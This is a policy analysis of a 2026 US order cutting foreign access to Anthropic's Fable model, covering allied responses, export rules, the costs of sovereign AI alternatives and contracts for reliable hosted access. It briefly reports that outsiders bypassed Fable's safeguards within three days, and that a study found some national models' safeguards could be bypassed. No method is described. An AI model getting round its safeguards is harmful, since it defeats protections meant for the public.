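Two days after the order, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it was the kind of thing that can happen when a country relies too heavily on certain models, and that it is never a good idea to have only one option. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology sovereignty, called the cutoff another wake-up call for Europe, and some European lawmakers called Washington's power a kill switch.

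These statements were in line with existing policies. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* reports that the EU began an initiative to reduce its dependence on foreign technology earlier in June, before the order. Kerry counts about 135 publicly funded sovereign AI projects in some 46 countries as of 2026, and many must have started before Fable existed. The order gave the projects' supporters a vivid example, which may matter more in a budget debate than any argument about theoretical risks.

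The American government had been trying to get the rest of the world to adopt American models, chips and standards, as its AI Action Plan calls for. Kerry thinks the order badly damaged this effort by treating allies as adversaries, much as the Snowden leaks had done. The White House replied that it was balancing innovation against security concerns that affected its allies too.

The lost sales are probably the smaller part of the exporter's cost. Nineteen days without a product loses the exporter about 5% of a year's sales. If foreign customers then move 10% of their spending to a second supplier for safety, the loss is twice as large in the first year and continues every year after. Anthropic had more at stake than most companies because it was preparing to go public. Bove points out that investors now had to consider that the government could switch off its models at will.

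Customers might put up with it. Leicht told Axios that no other country, including China, was close enough to the United States in chips and data centers to make the administration hesitate. A German company that wants the best model still has to buy it from an American company. But Leicht expected Chinese models, especially those with open weights, to become attractive backups for some uses.

Purchasing data are only weak evidence of such a change. Chinese models reached 57% of American companies' tokens on OpenRouter in one July week, soon after the outage. But that week may have been unusual, and Chinese companies were releasing new models at low prices. The think tank CEPA argues that Chinese competitors gained ground. That seems likely, but the OpenRouter figures can't separate the effect of the order from that of price.

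Security also suffered in the short run, because defenders couldn't use Mythos 5, a tool for their work, for two weeks. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a cybersecurity researcher who reviewed Amazon's findings and thought the prompts were ordinary questions a defender would ask. The researcher thought the government had harmed its own side by responding as it did.

### Rule changes since July

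A new Commerce Department rule on remote access took effect on November 19, but it covers chips, not models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a license before sending advanced chips to any data center they know will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of a standard performance measure, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A data center that starts serving such companies later also needs a license.

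Attaching conditions to exported chips is a more conventional way to control remote access. The law plainly covers a chip that crosses a border, so Commerce doesn't have to claim that every use of the chip is an export. The rule leaves open whether a question typed into Fable is an export.

It also formally abolished most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this removed the export category for model weights. Without a published category, a company can't look up whether its next model needs a license. If the government wants to restrict a model, it will most likely send another private letter.

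The same rule makes it harder for some countries to prepare for a cutoff. Sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a license, unless the buyer is an American company or its subsidiary and the exporter reports the sale. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data center in São Paulo more easily than a Brazilian one can. A Brazilian hospital that wants a local firm to run an open model as a fallback may have to wait for the U.S. government to license the chips.

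China has also moved to control its models, but it would restrict different activities. On October 16, it published a draft list of restricted exports that includes large language models, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). An account affiliated with the state broadcaster said foreigners could still use Chinese models through APIs, websites and apps without restriction. The controls would apply to transferring the technology or running it on servers abroad. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) adds that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a registration process for publishing models openly and licensing them overseas.

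The Chinese draft thus leaves hosted access unrestricted but supervises the spread of weights, which is close to what supporters of hosted access recommend. A country that plans to fall back on Chinese weights if an American provider cuts it off would welcome the draft less, since Beijing could stop the release of newer weights.

### A working safety feature or an unreliable foundation

Supporters of hosted access can cite what happened in June as evidence that it works as they promised. Outsiders found a way around Fable's safeguards within three days of its release. Anthropic blocked the bypass for every user, and no copies of the weights remained abroad with the weakness unfixed.

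This is a good argument for being able to change a model after release, but a weaker one for the order. The new classifier fixed the problem, and Anthropic could have installed it without banning anyone. A temporary shutdown made sense only if the bypass was dangerous in the meantime, and the two sides disagreed about whether it was. If Sacks was right, Anthropic should have withdrawn Fable before it received the letter. Users lost the model for 19 days because of an ability that, if Anthropic's tests were right, they could get elsewhere.

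Critics see the same events as proof that no country should build its economy on hosted access. The outage tested that claim only mildly, because Fable had been public for just three days. Few firms could have come to depend on it, and most could go back to the model they had used the week before. The nurse's app would probably have been unaffected. But the government's legal theory is not limited to new models. An order covering every American model would leave a foreign hospital with Chinese models, open weights and whatever its own country could run.

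The hospital can work out how much to spend on preparing for that possibility. If losing its model for three weeks would cost $400,000 in postponed operations and overtime, and maintaining a tested fallback costs $20,000 a year, the fallback is worth having when the chance of such an outage is above 5% a year. A second American provider would help with a commercial dispute, but an order like the one in June would require a fallback outside the US government's reach.

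Countries already depend on imported products, such as medicines, that can be withdrawn overnight. Few people think a health service should avoid foreign drugs because a regulator might recall one. But the June order lacked three usual features of a drug recall: published standards, a defect that other experts can check, and equal treatment regardless of nationality.

Many of the order's critics want Congress to legislate. Rozenshtein calls for a statute with meaningful standards and a defined process. An essay in War on the Rocks proposes a permanent institution that would treat every developer alike and take neither the government's nor the company's claims on trust. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, as long as the process is transparent and based on technical facts.

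Such a law would protect American companies from arbitrary orders, and foreign customers would benefit whenever it prevented a needless shutdown. But it would not necessarily give those customers any rights of their own. Even if Congress created a fair and careful procedure for deciding whether a model is too dangerous for foreigners to use, the hospital in Abu Dhabi could still lose access.

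## What sovereign alternatives cost and provide

A government that worries about losing access to American models could run foreign models in a local data center, adapt a model that anyone can download, train its own, or join an alliance that tries to match the best American models. These options cost from about $1 million to about $500 billion, and officials use the term "sovereign AI" for all of them.

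### What a state wants to control

Sovereign AI means a state's control over the AI it relies on, and how much a state should spend depends on which kind of control it wants. To keep patient records from foreign courts, it needs a local company to operate the servers. To make a model better at Hausa, it needs weights it can retrain. To keep hospitals running during a dispute with Washington, it needs weights and chips inside the country before the dispute begins. If it wants a model at least as good as any other country's, it has to build a frontier model itself.

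In *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, the digital policy scholar Belli (2026) defines AI sovereignty as a country's capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI systems. Belli counts eight layers that contribute to it, including chips, models, energy, connectivity, education and cybersecurity, and thinks most countries can't produce all eight at home. The essay recommends agency, interoperability and openness instead of self-sufficiency. Interoperability, for example, would let a ministry replace one supplier's model without rebuilding the software around it. On this view, a country whose regulators can test a foreign model properly already has some sovereignty, even if it owns no model.

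Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* (2026) is a memo from a workshop held five days after the June cutoff. It prefers the term "AI agency", meaning a country's ability to carry out choices that suit its interests, and expects countries to combine assured access to foreign models with a domestic fallback.

A state gains different kinds of influence from owning companies than from hosting factories. Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine recorded positions in the chain, but activity in Switzerland accounts for only one. Vietnam shows the reverse, with one position held by its companies and four from activity on its territory. Liu and Turobov caution that neither a company's headquarters nor local activity proves government control.

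### Who is paying

Kerry's count of about 135 publicly funded projects in some 46 countries probably comes from the Sovereign AI Index of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, though the numbers don't match exactly. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, an essay by one of the index's creators, gives the April 2026 total as 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions. By the end of June, the index had grown to 184 projects in 67 countries, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026).

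These totals measure interest better than capability. CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) counts model projects with as little as $250,000 of public money and infrastructure projects with as little as $2 million, including projects that governments have announced but not started. It excludes ordinary purchases of API access, so it would not count a ministry's purchase of a hosted model for every clinic in the country.

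Investment in sovereign AI is much more concentrated in a few countries than the projects are. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* (2026) attributes about 90% of disclosed investment to ten countries and nearly two-thirds to the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone. These figures include both planned and actual spending.

Announced investments in sovereign AI can far exceed government budgets. South Korea announced a $75 billion investment in June 2025, but its government's whole AI budget for 2026 was $6.7 billion, more than triple the previous year's (Crawford, Van Oosterom and colleagues, 2026, *Carney's Middle Powers Race to Thwart US-China Dominance of AI*). At that rate, the government would need about 11 years to spend the announced sum, unless private companies pay for much of it. The European Commission has a target of €422 billion over ten years for chips, data centers, AI and software,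 but in June it had not confirmed where the money would come from.

### Local data centers with foreign suppliers

The Abu Dhabi government's sovereign AI cloud has a budget of $3.54 billion and more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Oracle, an American company, operates it. On a much smaller scale, the University of Cape Town has a grant of about $4.2 million for a shared computing center, which is meant to serve about 100 researchers in its first year and 300 by its third.

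A local data center can provide excellent AI if a leading company agrees to put its model there, as OpenAI has done in the UAE. But the company can still withdraw the model, either by choice or because the US government orders it to.

*The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a brief for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), examines what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI sell to governments as sovereign AI. It concludes that these products often change how a country depends on American suppliers without ending that dependence.

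Nvidia has led or supported complete data centers, which it calls AI factories, in 25 countries. A government that buys one controls who uses the machines, but moving to another company's chips later could mean rewriting a lot of software. OpenAI adapts its products to local languages and needs, and sometimes helps finance data centers, but it doesn't let customers inspect or change the model. These partnerships can also end early, as when OpenAI shelved its planned data center project in Britain.

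The cloud companies sell three levels of protection:

1. The American company runs the servers but adds controls, such as encryption keys that the customer holds.
2. A local company runs them with American technology. In France, S3NS, which the defense group Thales controls, does this with Google's.
3. The servers have no connection to the American company's wider network, so local staff can keep them running if that network cuts them off.

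The second level protects better against American warrants, and the third against a sudden shutdown. Most buyers of the third level are armies, intelligence agencies and operators of critical infrastructure.

Stanford HAI discloses that it has taken money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and AWS, and that one of the brief's authors consults for Google. The main finding is more credible because it is unwelcome to these donors. The brief's advice that governments accept some dependence on American providers suits the donors better, but it is still reasonable because smaller companies that sell sovereign AI mostly rely on American chips or models too. According to CNAS, more than three-fifths of the projects in its index disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company.

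Counting American suppliers can exaggerate the danger, because some kinds of dependence cause trouble much sooner than others. A provider can cut off a hosted model within seconds of an order. Nvidia chips that a country already owns will keep working after an export ban, which will hurt only when the chips fail or the country needs more. The ban hurts sooner if the chips haven't arrived yet, as when US export controls held up Kazakhstan's first supercomputer. A data center that the country owns and staffs therefore gives quite good protection against a short cutoff, as long as it has model weights to run.

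### Adapting an open-weight model

The cheapest way to get those weights is to download them. A government can then train the model further on local text and run it without asking anyone's permission. As with Penda, fully fine-tuning a very large model might require about $1 million worth of chips, and collecting good text in Hausa and paying engineers could easily cost more.

Most governments that want their own model adapt an open one. Of the 25 model projects in the CNAS index with a disclosed base model, 14 used Llama. The adapted model is usually about as capable as its base, with some improvement in the local language. Because open models are so close behind the best hosted ones, this option offers by far the most capability for the money.

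Many public services don't need even that much. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026) found that small, locally run models performed about as well as a commercial chatbot that a national agency uses to answer questions about public services. This result applies to well-defined tasks, and a model that can explain how to renew a passport may not be able to help a bank respond to a cyberattack. According to Stanford FSI's memo, the division between "good enough" and frontier uses is critical in national plans and often unresolved.

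The government still depends on the developer for the next version, and Meta's future releases are uncertain. National projects could partly replace those releases, since 43 of the 50 government language models in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* have open weights or are due to have them. Kenya could in principle start from a Swiss or Korean model, though it would be weaker than Meta's.

A country without enough chips could ask someone else to run the model. The Public AI Inference Utility, a nonprofit, uses donated computing power from several countries to run public and sovereign models for free, according to *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025). This is useful for researchers and for trying out a model, but a hospital would want a firmer commitment than a donation.

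### Training a national model

Some governments don't want to depend on anyone else's releases. By June 2026, CNAS had counted 21 projects to train a model from scratch, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. All of their models are far behind the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion weights, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

Switzerland's Apertus, built by two federal universities and the national supercomputing center, is one of the best-known sovereign models. The canton of Ticino fine-tuned it to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that the fine-tuned model does this better than Meta's Llama Scout. This helps offices that can't send such documents abroad. But Ticino could have downloaded and fine-tuned a foreign model instead, so its success may owe more to the fine-tuning than to training a Swiss model. *Searching for European Alternatives*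 (2026) notes that the universities also worked with two American companies, Nvidia and Hewlett Packard Enterprise.

South Korea's government has gone further, choosing five teams to build models and supporting them with money, computing power and data. One team, led by the phone company SK Telecom, trained A.X K1, which has 519 billion weights and uses 33 billion of them for each token. Training took about 73 days on 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips, or 1.8 to 2.7 million chip-hours. At an illustrative rent of $3 per chip-hour, that would cost $5 million to $8 million.

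However, SK Telecom bought its chips, and 1,536 of them would cost $38 million even at the $25,000 that the older H100 cost in early 2025. Failed experiments, data and salaries add to that. Anyone can now download A.X K1 and use it commercially, so the public money also benefits other countries.

India's program, the IndiaAI Mission, is broader. It has a budget of more than 103 billion rupees (roughly $1.2 billion) for computing power, models and education, according to *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government chose Sarvam AI to build the first national model. Sarvam's efficient tokenizer for Indian languages is one of the clearest benefits of any national project. The program still depends on foreign capital and chips, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), which also mentions a supercomputer financed by the UAE.

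France relies mainly on a private company, Mistral. In June 2026, Mistral was reportedly in talks to raise $3.5 billion at a valuation of $23.2 billion (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). It is Europe's most valuable AI company, and other governments have built national models on its weights. Its models still lag behind American ones.

*Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025) tested ten models in the main languages of six countries. In some cases, a home-grown model was much less accurate than foreign models on questions about its own language and culture. The study also found that people could get past some of these models' safeguards, a weakness their promoters often overlook. Newer models may do better on both counts, but a ministry should test a national model against a downloaded one before ordering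 hospitals to use it.

### A frontier model built by an alliance

None of these options gives a country the best AI. Shortly after the June cutoff, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, estimated in *The Moonshot* (2026) that getting it would cost about $500 billion over four years.

| Expense | Leicht's estimate |
|---|---|
| About 3 million Nvidia Blackwell-class chips, in secure data centers | $275–300 billion |
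| Payments to reduce political opposition, such as energy subsidies | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying the useful parts of companies such as Mistral and Cohere | $25 billion |
| Renting computing power until the data centers open | $25 billion |
| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Access to American coding agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

The first members would probably be the EU, Canada and Australia. They have about 520 million people between them, so the project would cost each resident about $240 a year, the same as a ChatGPT Plus subscription.

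Leicht assumes that the project would need about as much computing power as one major American lab has already planned. It would serve fewer customers than that lab, but might need more research to catch up. It would use American companies' methods, because nobody knows whether a cheaper approach can reach the frontier. It would hire many of their researchers, at American pay. If all this worked, the alliance might have a frontier model about two years after starting.

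Leicht claims only that the numbers are the right order of magnitude. The staff budget allows $10 billion for 150 senior researchers over four years, but at the stated pay of $5 million to $8 million a year they would cost at most $4.8 billion. This discrepancy hardly affects the total. The price of chips matters far more, since a 20% increase in the first line of the table would add $55 billion to $60 billion.

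Getting chips may be harder for the alliance than raising money. It would have to buy them from an American company while competing with other American companies, and the US government could forbid the sale. Leicht proposes that the alliance threaten to withhold things American AI needs, such as chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML. This might work, but it would use up much of the members' bargaining power, and the US government could offer one member a better deal to leave.

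Leicht doubts that any of this will happen, and said in an interview with Reed (2026) that probably no treasury in the world would happily pay its share of such a speculative project with no clear way to earn the money back. Every six months of delay would add about $100 billion to the cost, which by that reckoning had reached about $600 billion by the end of 2026.

Existing alliances are much smaller. Canada and Germany agreed in February to work together to reduce their technological dependence, and in April the Canadian developer Cohere agreed to buy Germany's Aleph Alpha. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) offers governments four approaches: specialize in one part of the supply chain, align with one of the two AI superpowers, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several. The paper describes some dependence on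 American and Chinese technology as unavoidable. A country can combine these approaches, and all of them cost far less than the moonshot.

Leicht sees little strategic value in a model that stays a few months behind the frontier, but accepts that such models are useful where the frontier doesn't matter. If the best AI is decisive and the United States withholds it, a second-best model won't protect anyone. If the United States keeps selling it, importing is cheaper than building an alternative. This argument leaves out a short cutoff like the one in June. A slightly weaker model can be a good substitute for 18 days even if it would be a poor one over ten years.

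The four options would fare very differently if Washington cut a country off.

| Option | Capability | What stops at once | What gets worse later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local data center with a hosted American model | Close to the best | The model, and perhaps the whole site if an American company operates it | Everything else |
| Adapted open-weight model on local machines | Months behind the best | Nothing | No new chips or American weights |
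| National model on local machines | Far behind the best | Nothing | No new chips |
| Allied frontier model | The best, if the project succeeds | American coding agents, if the project still needs them | No new chips, which could end the project |

### China's offer

Chinese developers already supply much of what the second option needs. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) contrasts China's offer of cheap or free models with talks among the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, about access to American models for "trusted partners". On June 17, just after those talks and five days after the American order, China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, said that Beijing was speeding up the creation of a global AI cooperation organization and invited every country to join.

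The Chinese offer is attractive to a poor country because the country doesn't have to qualify as a trusted partner and can keep any weights it has downloaded if relations with Beijing worsen. A cheap Chinese API doesn't give that protection, since a Chinese company can close an account as easily as an American one.

Governments have begun to use Chinese base models in national projects. CNAS found hardly any before 2025, but by mid-2026 they appeared in six countries. Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the UAE had projects that used Alibaba's Qwen, and the Chinese company 01.AI helped Kazakhstan build its national model. American base models were still more common. The UAE uses Qwen in one project and OpenAI's models in another, which looks like a deliberate hedge.

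How long the supply will last is uncertain. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* reports that Alibaba, whose models five of those six countries use, is signaling a more closed approach. Stricter Chinese licenses and Beijing's draft export controls could limit the supply further. Chinese developers are adding conditions and holding back some models, but they still publish good ones, including GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights both came out in the second half of 2026.

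A cautious government can download the current models now, whether or not it plans to use them. GLM-5.3's weights would fit on an ordinary external drive. The government should test the models for the flaws that American lawmakers worry about, and it would still need machines to run them.

### What a fallback is worth

Those machines are the main expense, and a government can estimate how much it should spend on them much as the hospital in Abu Dhabi could. Let q be the chance of a cutoff in a given year, d the length of the cutoff in years, and F the value that the fallback would provide if a cutoff lasted a full year. The fallback is worth its yearly cost, K, if

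K < q × d × F

Suppose a hypothetical country has a q of 0.2, or one cutoff every five years on average, and an F of $2 billion. An 18-day cutoff lasts 0.049 years. Multiplying the three numbers gives about $20 million, so the country should pay up to $20 million a year to be ready for it. If the cutoff lasted a whole year, the limit would rise to $400 million.

The length of the cutoff therefore matters as much as its likelihood, and nobody has good evidence about either. The US government has cut off an AI model in this way only once.

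F is also easy to overstate. It is the difference between having the fallback and doing without it, not the full value of AI to the country. In June, when older Claude models stayed available, a national fallback would have added very little, but it would have added much more if the order had covered every American model. Because the fallback is weaker than the model it replaces, it recovers only part of the loss.

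The result also depends on how quickly the hospitals can switch. If they take ten days, the fallback helps for only eight days of an 18-day cutoff, and the $20 million falls to about $9 million. Practicing the switch regularly could be a better investment than buying more chips.

The formula can exaggerate the value of preparing for a long cutoff, because a country without a fallback would start building one once it lost access. If it could download an open model, rent machines from a local company and have hospitals using the model within three months of a year-long cutoff, the prepared country would be ahead for only those three months. That would justify spending $100 million a year instead of $400 million. This argument fails if the country has no suitable machines and can't import any, so more of the budget should go to chips than to software that engineers could install later.

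A fallback that people use every day has a lower net cost than one kept idle for an emergency. If the machines translate documents and answer passport questions all year, the government can subtract the value of that work from K. The government also learns from daily use whether the fallback works.

By the same formula, the allied frontier project is hard to justify as insurance. It would cost about $125 billion a year, so with a 20% yearly chance of a year-long cutoff, F would have to exceed $625 billion. The members would also have to expect large sales, or believe, as Leicht's scenario assumes, that a country without frontier AI would be at the mercy of those that have it.

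### Wasted money or bargaining power

Many experts think most countries should not train their own models. Ito (2026), in *AI sovereignty is about options, not ownership*, argues that AI moves too fast for national champions to be worthwhile, because competitors match leads that seem decisive within months. Ito, a co-founder of the Japanese company Sakana AI, would rather see countries learn to evaluate many models and switch between them. Threatening to withhold one model achieves little if a country can easily switch to another.

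Brookings' *Is AI sovereignty possible?* (2026) warns that governments may duplicate one another's investments or be left with assets nobody uses. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* calls full self-sufficiency too expensive, too slow and, for most countries, impossible. That is surely right, but it isn't an argument against a project like Apertus, which never aimed at self-sufficiency. It is harder to say what Apertus gives Switzerland that a fine-tuned copy of someone else's model would not.

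Building its own model may give a country more skilled engineers. Engineers who have trained a model know where its data came from and how training goes wrong, so they should be better at judging what a foreign company sells. They may also start companies or teach. These benefits are plausible but hard to measure, and some of the engineers will leave for better-paid jobs in California. A country that mainly wants to judge foreign models could fund a testing institute for much less. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor of technology and regulation, suggested to Nolan that Europe put its effort into smaller, more efficient models. She doubts that a race to close the gap is worth the cost if those models are only a few percentage points worse.

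A sovereign alternative also gives a country bargaining power. Suppose a hosted American model is worth $100 million a year to a health ministry, and a national model that is already running is worth $80 million. The American company can then charge at most $20 million more than the national model costs to run, because above that price the ministry would do better to use the national model. Without any alternative, the company could charge up to $100 million.

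But a downloaded model would give the ministry the same advantage. If the best open model is worth $90 million to it, the company can charge only $10 million extra, and the national model no longer affects the price. In this example, a country's bargaining power comes from being able to run a good model, whoever trained it. Stanford FSI's memo adds that other kinds of leverage, such as control of a scarce mineral, may work only once, since the companies will then look for another supplier.

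The case for national training therefore depends heavily on what other developers do. As long as Chinese and American companies keep publishing the weights of strong models, most countries would get more from adapting those models and buying machines than from training their own. If the companies stopped, a country that could only adapt models would have nothing new to adapt and would need years to assemble a team that could train one. Paying for such a team now insures against that outcome. Small countries can share the cost, as European universities and companies are doing with OpenEuroLLM, a project to train open models in the EU's 24 official languages.

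## Agreements that could make hosted access dependable

Suppose a health ministry can choose between two equally good hosted models that each cost $5 million a year. Before it signs, each supplier has to match the other's price. The ministry picks one and spends $10 million connecting it to patient records, testing it on local cases and training staff. Switching would now mean spending much of that $10 million again, so the ministry will put up with price increases that add up to almost the cost of switching. Economists call this the hold-up problem. It does harm even if the supplier never raises the price, because a ministry that foresees the danger may use the model less than it should.

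A long contract at a fixed price makes hosted access more dependable, but the supplier can still slow the service, tighten its limits or retire the model, and no contract can cover every such change. The supplier's government can also override the contract, as happened in June 2026, and that government may want something other than money, such as a trade concession.

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) how governments get this kind of power. Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because new users gain most by joining the hub that others already use. A government with legal authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). One of their main examples is SWIFT, the Belgian service through which banks send payment instructions.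 After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, under European sanctions and American pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks.

Hosted AI lets the United States obtain stored data through warrants and cut off foreign users through export orders. But a bank that leaves SWIFT can no longer reach other banks easily, whereas a hospital loses little by using a different model from other hospitals. AI is concentrated in a few companies mainly because training and chips are expensive. The power to cut off access is therefore weaker in AI than in payments, as long as good models exist outside US control.

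### Three risks and their remedies

Leicht's *Import Imperatives* distinguishes three risks for a country that imports AI and compares the exporter to a different kind of supplier for each.

| Risk | Leicht's comparison | Remedy | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher prices or a worse product | A predatory software company | Several suppliers, and software that works with any of them | All the suppliers raise prices when chips are scarce |
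| Reduced supply | OPEC, the oil exporters' group | Reserved capacity, spread over several places | The supplier blames a shortage that the contract doesn't cover |
| Complete cutoff | Russia | A fallback on secured local machines | The fallback is weaker than the model it replaces |

A remedy for one risk can be useless or wasteful against another. For example, a second American supplier doesn't help against an order that covers every American model. Building a national model would be a very expensive step if the only aim were to get lower prices.

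A contract for reserved capacity needs a penalty larger than the supplier's gain from breaking it. Suppose a ministry reserves machines for $10 million a year and, during a shortage, another customer offers $16 million for them. The supplier would gain $6 million by breaking the contract, so a smaller penalty won't stop it. Leicht warns that exporters can also pretend to face constraints that no contract covers, as oil producers have done. The ministry could guard against this by reserving particular machines that an auditor can inspect, instead of a share of a pool that only the supplier can see.

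Leicht thinks no country can eliminate the risk of a cutoff, because running its whole economy on its own models and machines would bankrupt it in peacetime. The exporter has a reason to hold back, since a cutoff would damage its credibility and its companies for years. The June order suggests that this may not deter officials who are worried about a single new model.

### National framework contracts

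Most users currently get foreign AI by downloading open weights, paying for an API or buying a subscription. Leicht considers all three too unreliable for a country as a whole, and proposes a framework agreement between a national government and a developer. The agreement would specify what the government receives and set minimum terms for private customers. The five-person company behind the nurse's app could then buy tokens with a notice period that it could not have negotiated alone.

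In a supply contract, the developer would promise access to the model, and the government might promise to buy a minimum amount. A court or an arbitrator would enforce the contract. Compensation for a breach is usually money, which helps a hospital that relies on the model less than a working model would. A better contract would require the developer to keep the old model running for several months and to pay for the move to another supplier.

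Such a contract would protect well against higher prices and fairly well against reduced supply. It would do little about a cutoff, because commercial contracts normally excuse a company from performing when a government order prevents it.

A country could also ask the US government to sign, as Britain did with the Technology Prosperity Deal. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht said the deal could be a model for cooperation but had worked badly in practice. American negotiators brought food safety standards into the talks in December 2025. Leicht concluded that an agreement with the US government is vulnerable to disputes over unrelated issues. Chatham House recommends that bilateral agreements state the conditions under which either side may suspend them. Such terms wouldn't prevent a dispute over food standards, but they would make clear that it wasn't a permitted reason to cut off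 a hospital's access.

### Data centers in exchange for access

Leicht would rather have countries deal directly with the developers, which are short of computing power. Under an arrangement called compute-for-access, a country would provide the land, electricity and permits for a large data center, ideally about one gigawatt within one to two years. In return, the developer would promise in writing to offer the same models in that country as in the United States. Leicht calls this access parity.

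Much of the enforcement would come from the developer's own interests. If the US government proposed to restrict exports of a new model, the developer would have to choose between breaking its contract and lobbying for an exemption. Its chip supplier, which also profits from the data center, would have a reason to lobby too. Arrangements like this, in which each side holds something the other would hate to lose, are a common solution to hold-up.

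The exchange is uneven at first because the country gives up land and grid capacity long before it can know whether the developer will keep its promise. The country could reduce this risk by requiring parity from the date it grants the permits and by releasing the electricity in stages. It could also lose leverage later, because a developer that builds enough capacity at home can do without a site abroad, and a data center full of American chips is of limited use to the host without a model to run on them.

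Parity also protects foreign users less than it seems to. The June order applied only to foreigners, which parity should prevent. But Anthropic couldn't check nationality, so everyone lost access to Fable. Leicht points out that the shutdown therefore didn't violate parity.

Leicht doesn't expect parity in the ordinary market to cover restricted models such as Mythos. For those, a country would also need firms that meet American security standards, including checks for ties to China. Even close allies may struggle with this. The interviewer, Tom Reed, cited a Wired report that the June controls were partly a response to Anthropic giving Mythos to the South Korean company SK Telecom, which officials alleged had Chinese ties.

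Leicht knew of no existing deal that included access parity. *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes a more recent deal that exchanges chips for security commitments. The U.S. Department of Commerce commits to authorizing exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips by 2028. American companies would operate 200,000 of them in Qatar, and the national company QAI would get the other 100,000. Qatar accepts rules on physical access, remote access and customer checks, and American officials will monitor compliance.

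The announcement mentions no right to use any American model. Qatar may still have done well, because chips it controls could run open-weight models during a cutoff. But Washington keeps most of its bargaining power until the chips arrive, since "up to 300,000" could mean far fewer.

### The trusted-partner proposal

In June, G7 leaders discussed getting around the American restrictions more quickly by exempting a limited number of trusted partners, either countries or companies, from the ban on foreigners. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) reports that delegates raised the idea mainly with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick around the summit's opening dinner in Evian, France. The partners would use the models to strengthen their defenses against cyberattacks, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties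 on AI* (2026).

Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* describes the bargain behind this idea, in which the United States would grant access and its partners would accept American conditions on use and oversight. No one publicly proposed a body to decide whether the United States had excluded a partner unfairly. A partner that broke the conditions would presumably lose access, but partners could only complain if the United States broke its promise of access.

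The leaders did not adopt the plan in their joint statement. They did agree on other measures, including shared data, impartial evaluations of AI and common methods for testing it (Bitter, 2026, *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*). Two weeks later, the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models, and the exemption was no longer urgent.

A White House program that decides who gets advanced models before the public still uses the term "trusted partner." The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* reports that developers' lists of partners will need explicit government approval. A White House official replied that the government doesn't approve releases and that companies take part voluntarily. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August that only participating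 companies would see the details of the administration's framework for reviewing models, which could have settled the matter, so outsiders couldn't tell whether any foreign government would qualify. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense institute RUSI, warns of decisions about access moving quietly out of open politics.

Some foreign institutions did get access. The European Union's cybersecurity agency received Mythos 5 three months after the first selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). In the meantime, the EU could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, a spokesman told Axios (*Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026). Having a second supplier helped, though both were American.

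Britain's experience shows how insecure this kind of access can be. In late September, the White House asked OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies to stop giving their models to Britain's AI Security Institute, on the grounds that American officials should test them first. Anthropic then restricted the institute's access to Claude Mythos 5.1. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), citing The Telegraph, reports that Washington reversed the decision in October. Britain is one of America's closest allies, and its institute helps developers find dangerous flaws. If Britain can lose access for weeks and regain it through diplomacy, a country with less influence should not rely on its status as a trusted partner to keep access.

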